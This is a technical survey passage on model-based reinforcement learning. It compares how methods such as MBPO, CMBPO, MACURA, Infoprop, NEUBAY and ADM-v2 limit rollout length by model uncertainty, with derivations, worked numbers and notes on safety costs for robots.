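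In practice, MBPO's horizon depends on training time. The MACURA paper (Frauenknecht et al.) lists the tuned schedules. The horizon stays at one step on HalfCheetah and Walker. On Hopper it rises from 1 to 15 between 20,000 and 100,000 real steps. On Ant it rises from 1 to 25 over the same period, and on Humanoid it reaches 25 at 300,000 steps.

After 60,000 steps on Hopper, halfway through the scheduled increase in rollout length, every rollout is 8 steps long, whether it starts in the middle of a familiar hop or just before an unfamiliar fall. Frauenknecht and colleagues object that such a schedule treats the model as equally accurate everywhere once training has lasted long enough. They also point out that it is hard to know in advance when to lengthen rollouts and how long to make them.

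### A cap on total uncertainty

CMBPO lets each rollout continue until its uncertainty reaches a cap. With $u$ as the average pairwise KL divergence between the seven networks' predictions, a rollout of final step $h$ must satisfy

$$\sum_{t=0}^{h}u(s_t,a_t)\le d_H .$$

Like the mixing limit, the cap $d_H$ depends on the first model's uncertainty. The designer chooses an initial horizon $h_0$ (5 steps on AntSafe and HalfCheetahSafe, 7 on AntCircle), and the cap is the total uncertainty that the first model accumulates from step 0 to step $h_0$. For example, if the initial uncertainty is 0.5 per step and $h_0=5$, the sum has six terms and the cap is 3.0.

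If the uncertainty is 0.1 at every step, a rollout can last 30 steps under this cap. If it is 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.6 at successive steps, the total reaches 3.0 after only four. The first pattern might occur when the robot walks slowly along a familiar corridor, and the second when it begins a fast turn. Both rollouts can come from the same policy in the same round of training, so a schedule based on time cannot give them different lengths.

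The cap also changes the mixing ratio. Together, the two rollouts contain 34 model samples with a total uncertainty of 6.0, an average of 0.18. That is below the limit of 0.30 from the earlier mixing example, so CMBPO would not need any real samples. If both rollouts instead had a fixed length of five steps, and the fast turn's uncertainty doubled again to 3.2, the average uncertainty over the ten samples would be 0.67 and the mixing ratio would have to rise to 0.55.

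A rollout's total uncertainty cannot exceed the cap, so the average uncertainty of the model samples is at most the cap divided by the mean rollout length. With a cap of 3.0 and a mixing limit of 0.30, adaptive resampling makes no adjustment as long as rollouts average at least ten steps. If the first model's uncertainty is the same at every step, this threshold is $(h_0+1)/(1-\alpha_0)$, which is about 9 steps for CMBPO's HalfCheetahSafe settings and 10 for the other two tasks. The mixing ratio therefore changes mainly when the cap has already made rollouts short.

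Stopping a rollout keeps unreliable samples out of the training data, but it gives the policy no signal that the next step was dangerous. If a rollout ends halfway through a fast turn, the cost of hitting the wall can enter the estimate only through the value network, which may be wrong about fast turns. Capping rollout length therefore limits errors from long predictions but makes the estimate depend more on the value network.

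### Why a sum?

Zanger and colleagues introduce the cap to limit accumulating errors. The chain rule of KL divergence gives a mathematical reason for adding the uncertainties instead of, say, averaging them or taking the largest.

Suppose that the model $P_m$ and the true dynamics $P$ generate trajectories from the same starting state under the same policy. The probability of a whole trajectory $\tau$ is the product of the probabilities of its parts:

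$$p(\tau)=\prod_{t=0}^{h}\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

The probability under the model, $p_m(\tau)$, has the same form with $P_m$ in place of $P$. Dividing one by the other cancels the policy's probabilities, and taking the logarithm turns the remaining product into a sum:

$$\ln\frac{p_m(\tau)}{p(\tau)}=\sum_{t=0}^{h}\ln\frac{P_m(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)}{P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)}.$$

The KL divergence is the average of this logarithm over trajectories that the model generates, so

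$$D_{KL}(p_m\,\|\,p)=\mathbb E_{p_m}\!\left[\sum_{t=0}^{h}D_{KL}\big(P_m(\cdot\mid s_t,a_t)\,\|\,P(\cdot\mid s_t,a_t)\big)\right].$$

The divergence between whole trajectories is exactly the expected sum of the one-step divergences. If the sum stays below a cap on every rollout, its average does too. The cap also bounds the divergence between state distributions at each step, which cannot exceed the divergence between whole trajectories. For total variation distance, the expected sum of the one-step distances is only an upper bound on the distance between trajectories.

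A sum of 3.0 means that the log-likelihood ratio favours the dynamics that produced the trajectory by 3.0 on average, which corresponds to odds of about 20 to 1. An observer who knew both the real and the learned dynamics and saw a typical 30-step model rollout that adds 0.1 per step could usually tell that it came from the model.

CMBPO only approximates this equality, because it sums disagreement instead of the true divergence, uses one rollout for all the networks, and follows mean predictions instead of random draws. The derivation justifies adding the per-step values, but the sum does not measure error.

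Even a true divergence of 3.0 would guarantee almost nothing. Pinsker's inequality gives

$$D_{TV}\le\sqrt{3.0/2}\approx1.22,$$

but a total variation distance can never be larger than 1. The inequality is informative only for sums below 2. The sharper Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, $D_{TV}\le\sqrt{1-e^{-D_{KL}}}$, gives 0.975, which still allows the two sets of trajectories to be almost entirely different. To keep the distance below 0.1 with Pinsker's inequality, the cap would have to be 0.02, and a rollout with an uncertainty of 0.1 per step would break it immediately.

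The cap is therefore relative to the first model's disagreement. A value of 3.0 allows as much total disagreement as that model showed over six steps, so the same value would allow more if the first model had been worse. The scale can also drift, as it can for the mixing ratio. If shrinking predicted variances raised the per-step uncertainty from 0.1 to 0.4, a 30-step rollout would end after 7 steps.

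### Ranking instead of a threshold

M2AC avoids the problem of scale by ranking rollouts from most to least certain. It runs many in parallel and, after each step, keeps the most certain ones, always in the same proportion, and ends the rest. If it kept half each time, 400 rollouts would fall to 200 after the first step, 100 after the second and 50 after the third.

This rule uses only the order of the uncertainties, so multiplying them all by ten would change nothing. That is an advantage when disagreement ranks errors correctly but is a poor measure of their size. But the rule also doesn't respond to real changes in the model's quality. It keeps 200 of the 400 first steps whether all of them are accurate or all are unreliable. Frauenknecht and colleagues observed this on Walker, where M2AC's average rollout length stayed constant throughout training although the model changed.

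M2AC also subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from the reward. Frauenknecht and colleagues argue that this penalty can keep an agent away from unfamiliar states whose data would improve the model. For an agent with a cost limit, avoiding such states to some extent might be desirable.

### MACURA's threshold for each step

MACURA measures the uncertainty of every model prediction with the geometric Jensen–Shannon divergence. If the uncertainty is below a threshold $\kappa$, MACURA keeps the sample. Otherwise it discards the sample and ends that rollout. Frauenknecht and colleagues use $\mathcal E$ for the certain region, the set of states where predictions under the current policy pass this test.

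The threshold comes from the first step of the rollouts. Each rollout starts from a stored real state, so the model should be fairly reliable there. In each round $k$, the program finds the value $q_k$ that 95% of the first-step uncertainties do not exceed. It then averages these values over all $K$ rounds so far and multiplies by a factor $\xi$:

$$\kappa=\frac{\xi}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}q_k .$$

If the first three values are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, their average is 0.3, and with $\xi=2$ the threshold is 0.6. Using only the latest value would give 0.4. Averaging therefore delays the threshold's response to improvements in the model, and it also keeps one unusual round from changing the threshold abruptly.

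Frauenknecht and colleagues kept the 95% quantile and a maximum of 10 steps for every task and tuned only $\xi$. They describe $\xi$ as a single, easily interpreted setting, but its best value ranged from 0.3 on Walker to 30 on Hopper. They recommend starting at 1 and raising it if learning becomes unstable late in training. If learning is unstable from the start, the model is probably poor and $\xi$ should be lower.

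### The theorem behind the threshold

MACURA's theorem compares rollouts in the model with rollouts of the same policy in the real environment. Both begin at the same stored state and stop just before either of them leaves $\mathcal E$. Let $\Delta p$ be the largest one-step total variation distance between true and predicted outcomes inside $\mathcal E$. For rollouts of $n$ steps, the reward collected in the environment satisfies

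$$R(\pi)\ \ge\ R_m(\pi)-2r_{\max}\,\Delta p\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^t(t+1).$$

As in Janner and colleagues' analysis, the distance between the two state distributions grows at each step by at most the one-step error, which is at most $\Delta p$ inside $\mathcal E$. The reward at each step differs by at most $2r_{\max}$ times that distance, and adding up these bounds gives the penalty.

A policy change that improves the reward in the model by more than the penalty also improves the reward in the environment. The penalty depends on the worst error inside $\mathcal E$, not on errors elsewhere, which is why rollouts are kept in a region where the model is accurate.

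The penalty still grows roughly with the square of the rollout length. Without discounting, with rewards between 0 and 1 and $\Delta p=0.05$, it is 5.5 for a 10-step rollout, more than half of the maximum reward of 10. At 19 steps it equals the maximum reward, and beyond that the theorem gives no useful bound. MACURA keeps its maximum of 10 steps because limiting each step's error does not stop the total from growing. Some later methods for learning from a fixed dataset have no such maximum.

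In the theorem, $\mathcal E$ should contain states where the true error is small, but MACURA can only check where disagreement is small. The theorem also stops a rollout when the real trajectory would leave $\mathcal E$. The program has no access to that trajectory, so it checks only the simulated one. Frauenknecht and colleagues assume that the two stay close together. A large model error could break this assumption just when the rollout should stop. For example, the simulated robot might stay on its feet inside $\mathcal E$ when the real one would already have fallen.

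The theorem also covers only the reward collected before the rollout stops. It could be adapted to safety by replacing rewards with costs and reversing the inequality, but it would still leave out any collisions after that point.

### How well the threshold works

Frauenknecht and colleagues compared MACURA with MBPO, M2AC and soft actor-critic on five simulated robots, with five runs each. MACURA learned much faster than the other model-based methods on Humanoid and Ant, the two tasks with the most state dimensions. Its final returns were higher than theirs on most tasks, and often higher than soft actor-critic's. It also did best on a version of HalfCheetah with random noise added to the actions, at all three noise levels tested.

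Part of this lead came from exploration. In the main comparison, MACURA added pink noise, in which successive disturbances are correlated, to its actions, while MBPO and M2AC acted without noise. When MBPO also used pink noise, it could compete with MACURA on some tasks with its tuned schedule. When neither used noise, MACURA was still the best method in most environments. The comparison with M2AC is less certain because Frauenknecht and colleagues had to write their own version of M2AC and had trouble making it stable.

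On Walker, MACURA's rollouts were short early in training and became longer as the model improved, as intended. Their average length could fall below one step because MACURA can reject a rollout's first prediction. Early in training, MACURA's samples had much lower average uncertainty than M2AC's or MBPO's. Later, MACURA and M2AC had similar average uncertainty. Frauenknecht and colleagues warn that an average can hide rare bad samples, which in their experience strongly affect learning.

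Shorter rollouts also produce less data, so MACURA scales the number of policy updates with how full its store of model samples is. On Walker, it ended up making slightly more than 40 updates per real step, compared with a fixed 30 for MBPO and M2AC. Raising those two to 40 made them unstable, so the extra updates alone do not explain MACURA's results.

Further experiments on Humanoid changed one part at a time:

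- With M2AC's ranking rule in place of the threshold, returns fell substantially.
- With a fixed threshold of 150 or 300, learning became unstable, though at different stages. MACURA's own threshold started comparatively high and fell during training. Rough data may be good enough for a first policy, while later improvements need more precise predictions.
- With a fixed 20 updates per real step, returns fell moderately.
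- Without exploration noise, they fell substantially, probably because the agent collected less varied data and $\mathcal E$ grew more slowly.

These results support adapting the threshold as the model changes. CMBPO's cap is more like the fixed thresholds, since the program sets it once from the first model. But CMBPO adds up a different measure and uses a different policy algorithm, so the Humanoid result does not show that its cap would fail in the same way.

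### When the threshold is too strict

A high $\xi$ lets unreliable samples into the training data and makes model exploitation easier, but a low $\xi$ made learning unstable on Humanoid. Frauenknecht and colleagues suspect that strict filtering leaves model samples from only a narrow range of situations. The networks that estimate future reward would then train repeatedly on similar data and overfit, fitting those samples closely but giving poor estimates elsewhere.

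The threshold can become too strict even if $\xi$ stays fixed. Late in training, the model is often very certain about stored states, so the first-step uncertainties fall and the threshold falls with them. Frauenknecht and colleagues therefore set $\xi$ above 1 on every task except Walker, where the model was poor even for single steps. Overfitting remained a problem in longer runs. When they extended training on HalfCheetah from 400,000 to a million real steps, both MACURA and MBPO became unstable.

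A stricter uncertainty threshold is therefore not automatically safer for a robot with a cost limit. If the filter removes nearly every fast turn, the value networks will have little data on fast turns when the policy first tries one. But the experiments measured only returns, so they do not show how often such instability leads to collisions. They also used soft actor-critic instead of CMBPO's constrained updates.

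### Removing epistemic noise from predictions

Stopping a rollout early does not correct errors in the steps before it stops. At each step, MBPO and MACURA pick a network at random and draw the next state from its prediction. This trajectory sampling adds the differences between the networks' predictions to the randomness of the environment. A simulated robot therefore moves more erratically than a real one, even if the networks are right on average.

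*On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish et al., 2025) introduced Infoprop, a method designed to remove this extra randomness. Infoprop treats the model as a noisy channel, like a bad telephone line. The signal is what the environment would do, including its own randomness, and the noise comes from the networks' lack of data. Each step of a rollout has four parts.

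**Combine the networks.** The program merges their predictions into one Gaussian and gives more weight to networks that predict less variance:

$$\bar\Sigma=\Big(\frac1E\sum_e\Sigma_e^{-1}\Big)^{-1},\qquad \bar\mu=\bar\Sigma\,\Big(\frac1E\sum_e\Sigma_e^{-1}\mu_e\Big).$$

**Measure the epistemic variance.** This is the spread of the networks' means around the combined mean:

$$\Sigma^\Delta=\frac1E\sum_e(\mu_e-\bar\mu)(\mu_e-\bar\mu)^\top .$$

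**Draw a sample.** The program draws a state $\hat s$ from one randomly chosen network, as trajectory sampling does.

**Correct the sample.** It then estimates which real state the sample corresponds to. The gain $K$ determines how much of the sample's deviation from the combined mean to keep:

$$K=\bar\Sigma\,(\bar\Sigma+\Sigma^\Delta)^{-1},\qquad \tilde\mu=\bar\mu+K(\hat s-\bar\mu),\qquad \tilde\Sigma=(I-K)\,\bar\Sigma .$$

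The rollout continues from a random draw with mean $\tilde\mu$ and variance $\tilde\Sigma$. The correction is a Kalman update, a standard way of combining a prediction with a noisy measurement.

If two networks predict a position with means of 0 and 1 and a variance of 1 each, the combined prediction has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 1. Both means are 0.5 away from the combined mean, so the epistemic variance is 0.25. The gain is $1/(1+0.25)=0.8$, and the remaining variance is $(1-0.8)\times1=0.2$. If the sample is 1.5, Infoprop moves its estimate to $0.5+0.8\times1=1.3$ and draws the next state around that value with a standard deviation of about 0.45.

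Averaged over all possible samples, the next state has a variance of $0.8^2\times1.25+0.2=1$, which equals the networks' estimate of the environment's own variance. Trajectory sampling would give 1.25, because it adds the epistemic variance. If each step of a random walk independently added the extra 0.25, the variance after 30 steps would be 37.5 instead of 30.

Frauenknecht and colleagues demonstrated the effect on a one-dimensional random walk. They trained five very small networks on it and generated 1,000 rollouts of 100 steps with each method. The rollouts from trajectory sampling soon spread far too widely. Infoprop's rollouts stayed close to the true distribution, with slightly more spread.

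Infoprop's correction assumes that, in the region where the model is certain, the networks don't underestimate the environment's randomness and their predictions have no shared bias. It therefore cannot correct an error that all the networks share.

### Infoprop's two limits

Infoprop also uses the remaining variance $\tilde\Sigma$ to measure uncertainty. With a perfect model, the networks agree, the gain is 1, and the sample leaves no uncertainty about the corresponding real state. As the networks disagree more, the same sample could correspond to a wider range of real states. Infoprop quantifies this uncertainty as entropy, in bits. It divides each state dimension into small intervals so that the entropy of a continuous quantity is well defined.

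Frauenknecht and colleagues use the chain rule for entropy to prove that the entropies along a rollout add up to the total uncertainty about the real trajectory that corresponds to the simulated one. This gives Infoprop a cumulative limit similar in form to CMBPO's, as well as a per-step limit like MACURA's.

Each time the program retrains the model, it calculates the one-step entropies of all stored real transitions. The per-step limit is the 99% quantile of these entropies. The cumulative limit is 100 times their 1% quantile, which is the loss that 100 exceptionally accurate steps would cause. If an exceptionally accurate step loses 0.5 bits and an ordinary one 2.5 bits, the cumulative limit is 50 bits and an ordinary rollout lasts 20 steps. The program applies both limits to each state dimension separately and ends the rollout as soon as any dimension exceeds either. Unlike CMBPO's cap,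 these limits change as the model changes.

A per-step limit and a cumulative limit catch different problems. The table applies a cumulative limit of 3.0 and a per-step limit of 0.5 to four made-up rollouts. For simplicity, it uses the same uncertainty values for every rule, although the three methods measure uncertainty differently.

| Uncertainty at successive steps | Cumulative limit, as in CMBPO | Per-step limit and 10-step maximum, as in MACURA | Both limits, as in Infoprop |
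|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 throughout | 30 steps | 10 steps | 30 steps |
| 0.45 throughout | 6 steps | 10 steps | 6 steps |
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 1.6, 3.2 | 4 steps | 2 steps | 2 steps |
| 2.9, then 0.05 throughout | 3 steps | 0 steps | 0 steps |

In the last row, the cumulative limit allows a very unreliable first prediction and two more steps after it. Those two steps have low uncertainty, but they may start from a state the robot could not have reached.

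Infoprop's entropy also has a weakness, as it can fall when the networks disagree more clearly. In one dimension, the remaining variance is $\bar\Sigma\Sigma^\Delta/(\bar\Sigma+\Sigma^\Delta)$, which is always smaller than the noise that the networks predict. Suppose the two networks still predict 0 and 1 but with standard deviations of 0.1. CMBPO's pairwise divergence rises from 0.5 to 50, reflecting the much clearer disagreement, but Infoprop's remaining variance falls from 0.2 to just under 0.01, and its entropy falls with it. The rollout would continue near 0.5, where both networks assign very low probability. The assumption about predicted noise is meant to exclude such cases from the certain region, but Infoprop uses this same entropy to set that region's boundary.

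### Results with longer rollouts

Frauenknecht and colleagues trained an agent on Hopper for 120,000 real steps and compared the quality of rollouts from MBPO, MACURA and Infoprop. MBPO's 11-step rollouts spread widely. MACURA's rollouts, which had at most 10 steps, were more consistent with real data, and Infoprop's stayed consistent for up to 100 steps. When all three methods were allowed to run for 100 steps, MACURA's rollouts also became unreliable towards the end. The comparison shows individual dimensions of Hopper's state, so it illustrates the effect but doesn't measure the error of the whole prediction.

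Infoprop-Dyna, which trains soft actor-critic on these rollouts, performed as well as MACURA or better on HalfCheetah, Walker, Hopper and Ant. It clearly outperformed MBPO and needed a fraction of the real steps that soft actor-critic used. It used the same uncertainty settings on all four tasks, which is an advantage over MACURA's factor, but the settings for training the model and the agent differed between tasks. Rollouts were much longer than with earlier methods on every task except Ant, where they became shorter during training, possibly because the model had overfitted to its earliest data.

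Better data did not always make training more stable. On Humanoid, returns became unstable towards the end of training, although the model samples still matched the real data well. The value networks' error peaked when returns dropped. Frauenknecht and colleagues had already reduced the number of policy updates, which made learning slower than with MACURA. More updates made the instability start earlier.

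Frauenknecht and colleagues also varied the per-step limit on Hopper. The strictest setting, a 97% quantile, produced the best data but unstable returns throughout training. A 99.99% quantile gave a steadier learning curve than the usual 99%. This fits the earlier result with MACURA's strict threshold, and they again suspect overfitting in the value networks. The two results are not independent confirmation, since they come from the same research group and the same type of agent.

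### Eleven minutes on a real robot

Frauenknecht and colleagues' 2026 position paper describes how the Mini Wheelbot, a small unicycle robot, learned to race with Infoprop from 11 minutes of real interaction. The robot is naturally unstable and moves fast, so its controller has to react quickly. The agent controlled the motor torques directly, without a conventional balancing controller.

Training alternated between the robot and a computing cluster. The robot drove under its policy and sent the recorded data to a laptop, which added them to the dataset. The program then retrained the ensemble and ran many Infoprop rollouts in parallel on the cluster to improve the policy. The robot used the new policy in the next round. The resulting policy substantially outperformed a nonlinear model predictive controller, which repeatedly plans a short sequence of actions with a model of the robot.

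The result shows that rollouts from a learned ensemble can train a policy for real, unstable hardware, where friction and delays are harder to predict than in a simulator. The experiment compares two complete systems, so we cannot tell how much of the gain came from Infoprop's limits, its corrected predictions or the large amount of computation. The 11 minutes include only time on the robot. The task was to race well and did not require keeping a cost return below a limit. Dyna-SAuR, from the same research group, addresses safety during learning separately by using Infoprop rollouts to train a safety filter.

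## Does a rollout still need a fixed maximum length?

MACURA ends every rollout after 10 steps, even if the model's uncertainty is still low, and Infoprop limits total uncertainty as well as the uncertainty of each step. Some recent methods use neither limit and still learn good policies from rollouts of several hundred steps. Most of them come from offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns only from a fixed dataset. They show that high returns do not always require a cap. But the models needed special features to predict that far, and none of the experiments measured safety costs.

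### Why a short rollout can be less accurate

The value network's estimate at the end of a rollout can also be wrong. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, analyse how this error affects the value of the starting state. Suppose the network's estimate for the last state of an $H$-step rollout is off by $\varepsilon$, and each update along the rollout leaves an error of at most $\delta$. The error at the starting state is then at most

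$$\delta\sum_{j=0}^{H-1}\gamma^j+\gamma^H\varepsilon .$$

With a discount factor of 0.99, overestimating the last state's value by 50 can add about 48 to the starting state's estimated value in a 5-step rollout, but only about 4 in a 250-step rollout.

Overestimates are a particular problem in offline learning. A short rollout can end in a state whose value the program uses to calculate other values but never updates, so that value may stay wrong. If it is too high, the policy learns to prefer actions that lead to that state. An agent that could still act in the environment would try those actions and learn that they were worse than expected, but an offline agent cannot.

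The bound measures error against the correct value under the learned model, so it leaves out the model's own errors, which accumulate with every step. A longer rollout is therefore better only if the model's predicted rewards are more accurate than the value network's estimates.

### Stopping on uncertainty alone

Offline methods usually limit overestimation by penalising uncertain actions and keeping rollouts short. Ni and colleagues' algorithm, NEUBAY, does neither. It trains an ensemble of 100 networks and treats each as a possible version of the environment. It picks one network for each rollout, whereas MBPO picks a new one at every step. The policy has a memory of the current run, so it can adapt as it infers which version it is in. Training maximises the average return over all the networks.

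NEUBAY measures uncertainty by the standard deviation of the networks' mean predictions. Its limit is the $\zeta$-quantile of this measure over all the states and actions in the dataset. A rollout ends when its uncertainty exceeds this limit, when the task ends or when the task's time runs out. In the main experiments $\zeta=1$, so the limit is the highest uncertainty in the dataset.

With this setting, the longest rollouts lasted 256 to 1,000 steps on 21 of the 23 tasks with a 1,000-step limit. The 75th percentile of rollout length was between 64 and 512 steps. Ni and colleagues also tried stricter limits on D4RL and NeoRL, two collections of offline datasets. In the table, a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. The second column gives what the average rollout length would be if each step's uncertainty were drawn independently from the dataset.

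| Quantile $\zeta$ | Length with independent draws | Score on 12 D4RL walking and running datasets | Score on 9 NeoRL datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 22.5 | 16.7 |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 45.1 | 36.3 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 69.6 | 58.8 |
| 1.0 | no uncertainty stop | 80.1 | 64.7 |

At $\zeta=0.9$, the score was 5 or less on 16 datasets, and the value estimates were far above the returns the policies achieved. This supports the argument for long rollouts, but the comparison favours $\zeta=1$ because Ni and colleagues had tuned the other settings for it. The drop from 80.1 to 22.5 is probably too large for tuning alone to explain.

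The result also depends on how the model is built. Layer normalisation, which rescales a network's internal features to a fixed size at every step, limits how far one prediction can move the state. On a running task, predictions from a model without it diverged after about 10 steps. Using 5 networks instead of 100 lowered the average D4RL score from 80.1 to 65.9. Long rollouts also worked best with a large share of real data. MBPO's usual 5% often gave poor results, and Ni and colleagues recommend between 50% and 95%.

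Removing the cap did not make NEUBAY the best method overall. It had the highest mean score on seven of 33 datasets, and three of those gains were statistically significant. On the D4RL walking and running tasks, it averaged 80.1 and the best conservative method averaged 83.6. On NeoRL, the averages were 64.7 and 73.3. The gap was much larger on AntMaze, where a four-legged robot must navigate a maze. NEUBAY scored 28.8, and the best other model-based method scored 64.9. Ni and colleagues attribute this partly to frequent contact, which is hard to model, and to narrow data.

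NEUBAY was among the best methods on only 3 of the 15 datasets with narrow coverage. These datasets contain little variety of behaviour, as when a robot has only ever walked slowly. On one of them, for a hopping robot, adding an uncertainty penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8.

The stopping rule also has weaknesses. With $\zeta=1$, a single unusual transition sets the limit for every rollout. In the published pseudocode, the step that exceeds the limit stays in the training data, whereas MACURA discards it. The rule does not limit total uncertainty, so a rollout can continue for hundreds of steps just below the threshold. Without discounting, MACURA's theorem gives a useful bound for a 500-step rollout only if the largest one-step error is below about 0.002.

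### Rollouts as long as the task

In *ADM-v2*, Lin, Xiao and colleagues (2026) changed the model so that it feeds its own predictions back less often. ADM-v2 takes a starting state and a sequence of up to $m$ actions, and predicts the state after each action without using the predicted states in between. It restarts from a predicted state only after $m$ steps. With $m=5$, a 1,000-step rollout restarts 199 times, compared with 999 for a one-step model. Errors can still enter through the actions, because the policy chooses them based on predicted states.

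ADM-v2 makes $m$ predictions of every state, each from a different earlier state, and uses their spread as its uncertainty estimate. Rollouts run for the full length of the task. The algorithm subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from its value estimates instead of stopping rollouts early.

Lin and colleagues bound the gap between a policy's return in the model and in the environment. The part due to model error is

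$$\frac{2\gamma r_{\max}\,\delta_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma^m)},$$

where $\delta_{\max}$ is the largest average total variation distance between true and predicted states, over predictions of 1 to $m$ steps. With $m=1$, this is the corresponding term for an ordinary one-step model. For rewards between 0 and 1, a discount factor of 0.99 and a distance of 0.05, it is 990 for $m=1$ and about 202 for $m=5$. A five-step prediction would normally be less accurate than a one-step prediction, but the bound still favours ADM-v2 if its largest error is less than 4.9 times the one-step error. Neither number is a useful guarantee, since the highest possible return is 100.

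ADM-v2's measured returns are more impressive. They averaged 87.6 on the 12 D4RL datasets and 79.0 on the nine from NeoRL, while the best earlier method in the comparison averaged 83.7 and 70.3. Full-length rollouts did much worse with other models. MOPO, an offline method that uses an ordinary ensemble and an uncertainty penalty, fell from 70.3 with short rollouts to 36.5 with full-length ones, and ADM-v2's predecessor fell from 81.0 to 56.4. When Lin and colleagues varied the length from 10 to 1,000 steps on four tasks, only ADM-v2 improved consistently as rollouts grew longer.

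An ordinary ensemble with a penalty therefore still needed short rollouts. NEUBAY also uses one-step models, but it has far more of them, normalises their features and stops a rollout when their predictions become uncertain. Ni and colleagues point out that ADM-v2 gained most from long rollouts when its penalty was strong. With a light penalty, very long rollouts could reduce its performance.

### Stopping rollouts while the model is still learning

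*Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (Zymla, Thiele and Pitz, 2026) applies an uncertainty limit to the rollouts that train the dynamics model itself. The model, of the four-legged robot ANYmal D, receives 32 recorded steps and predicts the next 32, using each prediction as input for the next. It is trained to reduce the error across all 32 predictions. Early in training, the later predictions take computing time but are so inaccurate that they may hinder learning.

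The program adapts rollout length but still caps it at 32 steps. During a warm-up of 50 rounds of one-step training and 10 rounds with all 32 steps, it sets a limit on how much the model's five output heads may disagree. This limit is the median disagreement at the second predicted step over the last 10 rounds, averaged over at least three training runs, and it then stays fixed. After the warm-up, the program stops a batch of rollouts at the first step, from the fourth onwards, where the batch's average disagreement reaches the limit. As the model improves, disagreement falls and rollouts become longer.

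The table compares it with two fixed lengths. Errors are in standard deviations of the data, so a model that always predicted the average would score about 1. The last column shows the number of rollout steps needed to match the accuracy of training with a fixed length of 32.

| Training rollouts | Error over 32 steps | Error over 160 steps | Rollout steps needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 32 steps | 0.314 | 0.429 | 3,250 |
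| Fixed at 8 steps | 0.274 | 0.458 | 1,090 |
| Adaptive, 4 to 32 steps | 0.288 | 0.389 | 924 |

The adaptive method needed 72% fewer rollout steps than a fixed length of 32. A fixed length of 8 reduced the steps by almost as much and gave the lowest error on 32-step predictions, but it did worse than the adaptive method on longer ones. In one example, the robot pose predicted by the model trained with a fixed length of 8 had collapsed by step 96, while the adaptively trained model's prediction stayed close to the real movement for all 160 steps.

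Zymla and colleagues also recorded the rollout lengths from adaptive runs and repeated the training with the same lengths but no uncertainty check. The resulting models were equally accurate, within the variation between runs. The benefit therefore came from starting with short rollouts and lengthening them, and the uncertainty limit was a way to find a good schedule automatically. They did not test a simple hand-written schedule, which might have done as well. When they used the models to train policies in simulation, they saw no clear difference between adaptive and fixed-length training.

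### Where fixed lengths still work

Fixed lengths also remain competitive in online learning, where the agent continues to collect data. *Double Horizon Model-Based Policy Optimization* (Kubo, Parmas and Ishii, 2025) uses two fixed lengths, one for each purpose of a rollout. A 20-step rollout from a stored state generates states that the current policy is likely to reach, which reduces the mismatch with data from older policies. Rollouts of 5 steps from those states then provide the estimates for updating the policy.

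The second kind has to be short for a reason other than model error. To calculate how a small change in each action would affect later rewards, the program multiplies derivatives from step to step. Over many steps the product can become extremely large, which makes policy updates unstable.

On 10 tasks, the method learned faster with both rollouts than with either one alone. The same two lengths worked on every task, while MACURA needed a different threshold factor for each. On five simulated robots, Kubo and colleagues matched or exceeded MACURA's returns with the same number of real steps and about a seventeenth of the computing time on average. The time saving comes mainly from making fewer policy updates (one per real step, compared with 20 for MACURA on the humanoid), so it is not evidence against adaptive lengths.

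Neither rollout has an uncertainty check. A 5-step rollout can start from the end of a 20-step one, so its last state may be 25 predictions away from anything the robot has observed. In unfamiliar situations, that would be a concern for a robot with a cost limit.

WIMLE, which gives uncertain model samples less influence in training, uses the weight

$$w=\frac{1}{\sigma+1},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the predictions, averaged over the reward and all state dimensions. A sample with $\sigma=0.25$ has a weight of 0.8, and one with $\sigma=3$ has a weight of 0.25. Real samples have a weight of 1. Later steps usually have less influence because uncertainty tends to grow along a rollout.

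This weighting made WIMLE less sensitive to rollout length but did not remove the need to choose one. Aghabozorgi and colleagues tested lengths of 1, 4, 6 and 8 steps on the humanoid running task. Performance improved up to 6 steps and stayed about the same at 8. They chose a length of at most 8 steps for each task by experiment. They list this tuning as a limitation that future work could address by adapting the length to the model's confidence.

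Because $\sigma$ includes aleatoric uncertainty, it can be high even when the model correctly predicts the range of outcomes, for example on a floor that is sometimes slippery. Training then gives those samples less weight, although they may be the ones that show how often the robot falls. In theory, a sufficiently flexible value network would still learn the right average, but a less flexible one may fit such situations less closely.

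*Dual-Enhanced Model-Based Policy Optimization* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) introduces DEMBPO, an algorithm that adapts both the length and the direction of rollouts. It learns a second, backward model that predicts which state and action could have led to the current state. DEMBPO estimates how quickly errors would accumulate in each direction and favours the direction in which they would accumulate more slowly. Wang and colleagues report that it learned from fewer real steps than earlier model-based methods on five simulated robots.

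A backward rollout could be useful for safety because it can start from a recorded collision with a wall and generate different paths that lead to it. A forward rollout that starts from slow walking might never reach the wall. But DEMBPO selects the rollout direction by estimated model error, not by how much the rollout would reveal about safety costs, so it could avoid backward rollouts from collisions if contact is hard to predict.

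### High returns and a cost limit

A cost limit like CMBPO's applies to a whole run, and full-length rollouts could estimate the cost return without relying on a value network. Lin and colleagues tested a similar use for rewards on 15 tasks. ADM-v2 predicted the returns of given policies more accurately than five model-free methods and four other dynamics models, and it ranked the policies better. Lin and colleagues did not test whether it can predict rare collisions equally well. A longer rollout would not by itself correct a wrong contact probability, and if all the networks shared the error, no uncertainty limit would end the rollout.

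Maximising an average over possible environments also has a different effect on costs. Suppose half of NEUBAY's networks predicted a cost return of 4 for a new policy and the other half predicted 14. The average is 9, which is below a limit of 10, but the policy would be unsafe if the second half were right. A worst-case method would reject it.

NEUBAY's policy may also try unfamiliar actions after training. Ni and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between two options, one of which never appears in the data. A method with a large enough uncertainty penalty always takes the familiar option. NEUBAY briefly tries the unfamiliar one, so it earns slightly less than the penalised method if that option is worse and clearly more if it is better. If the unfamiliar option were a fast turn next to a wall, the brief trial could cause a collision.

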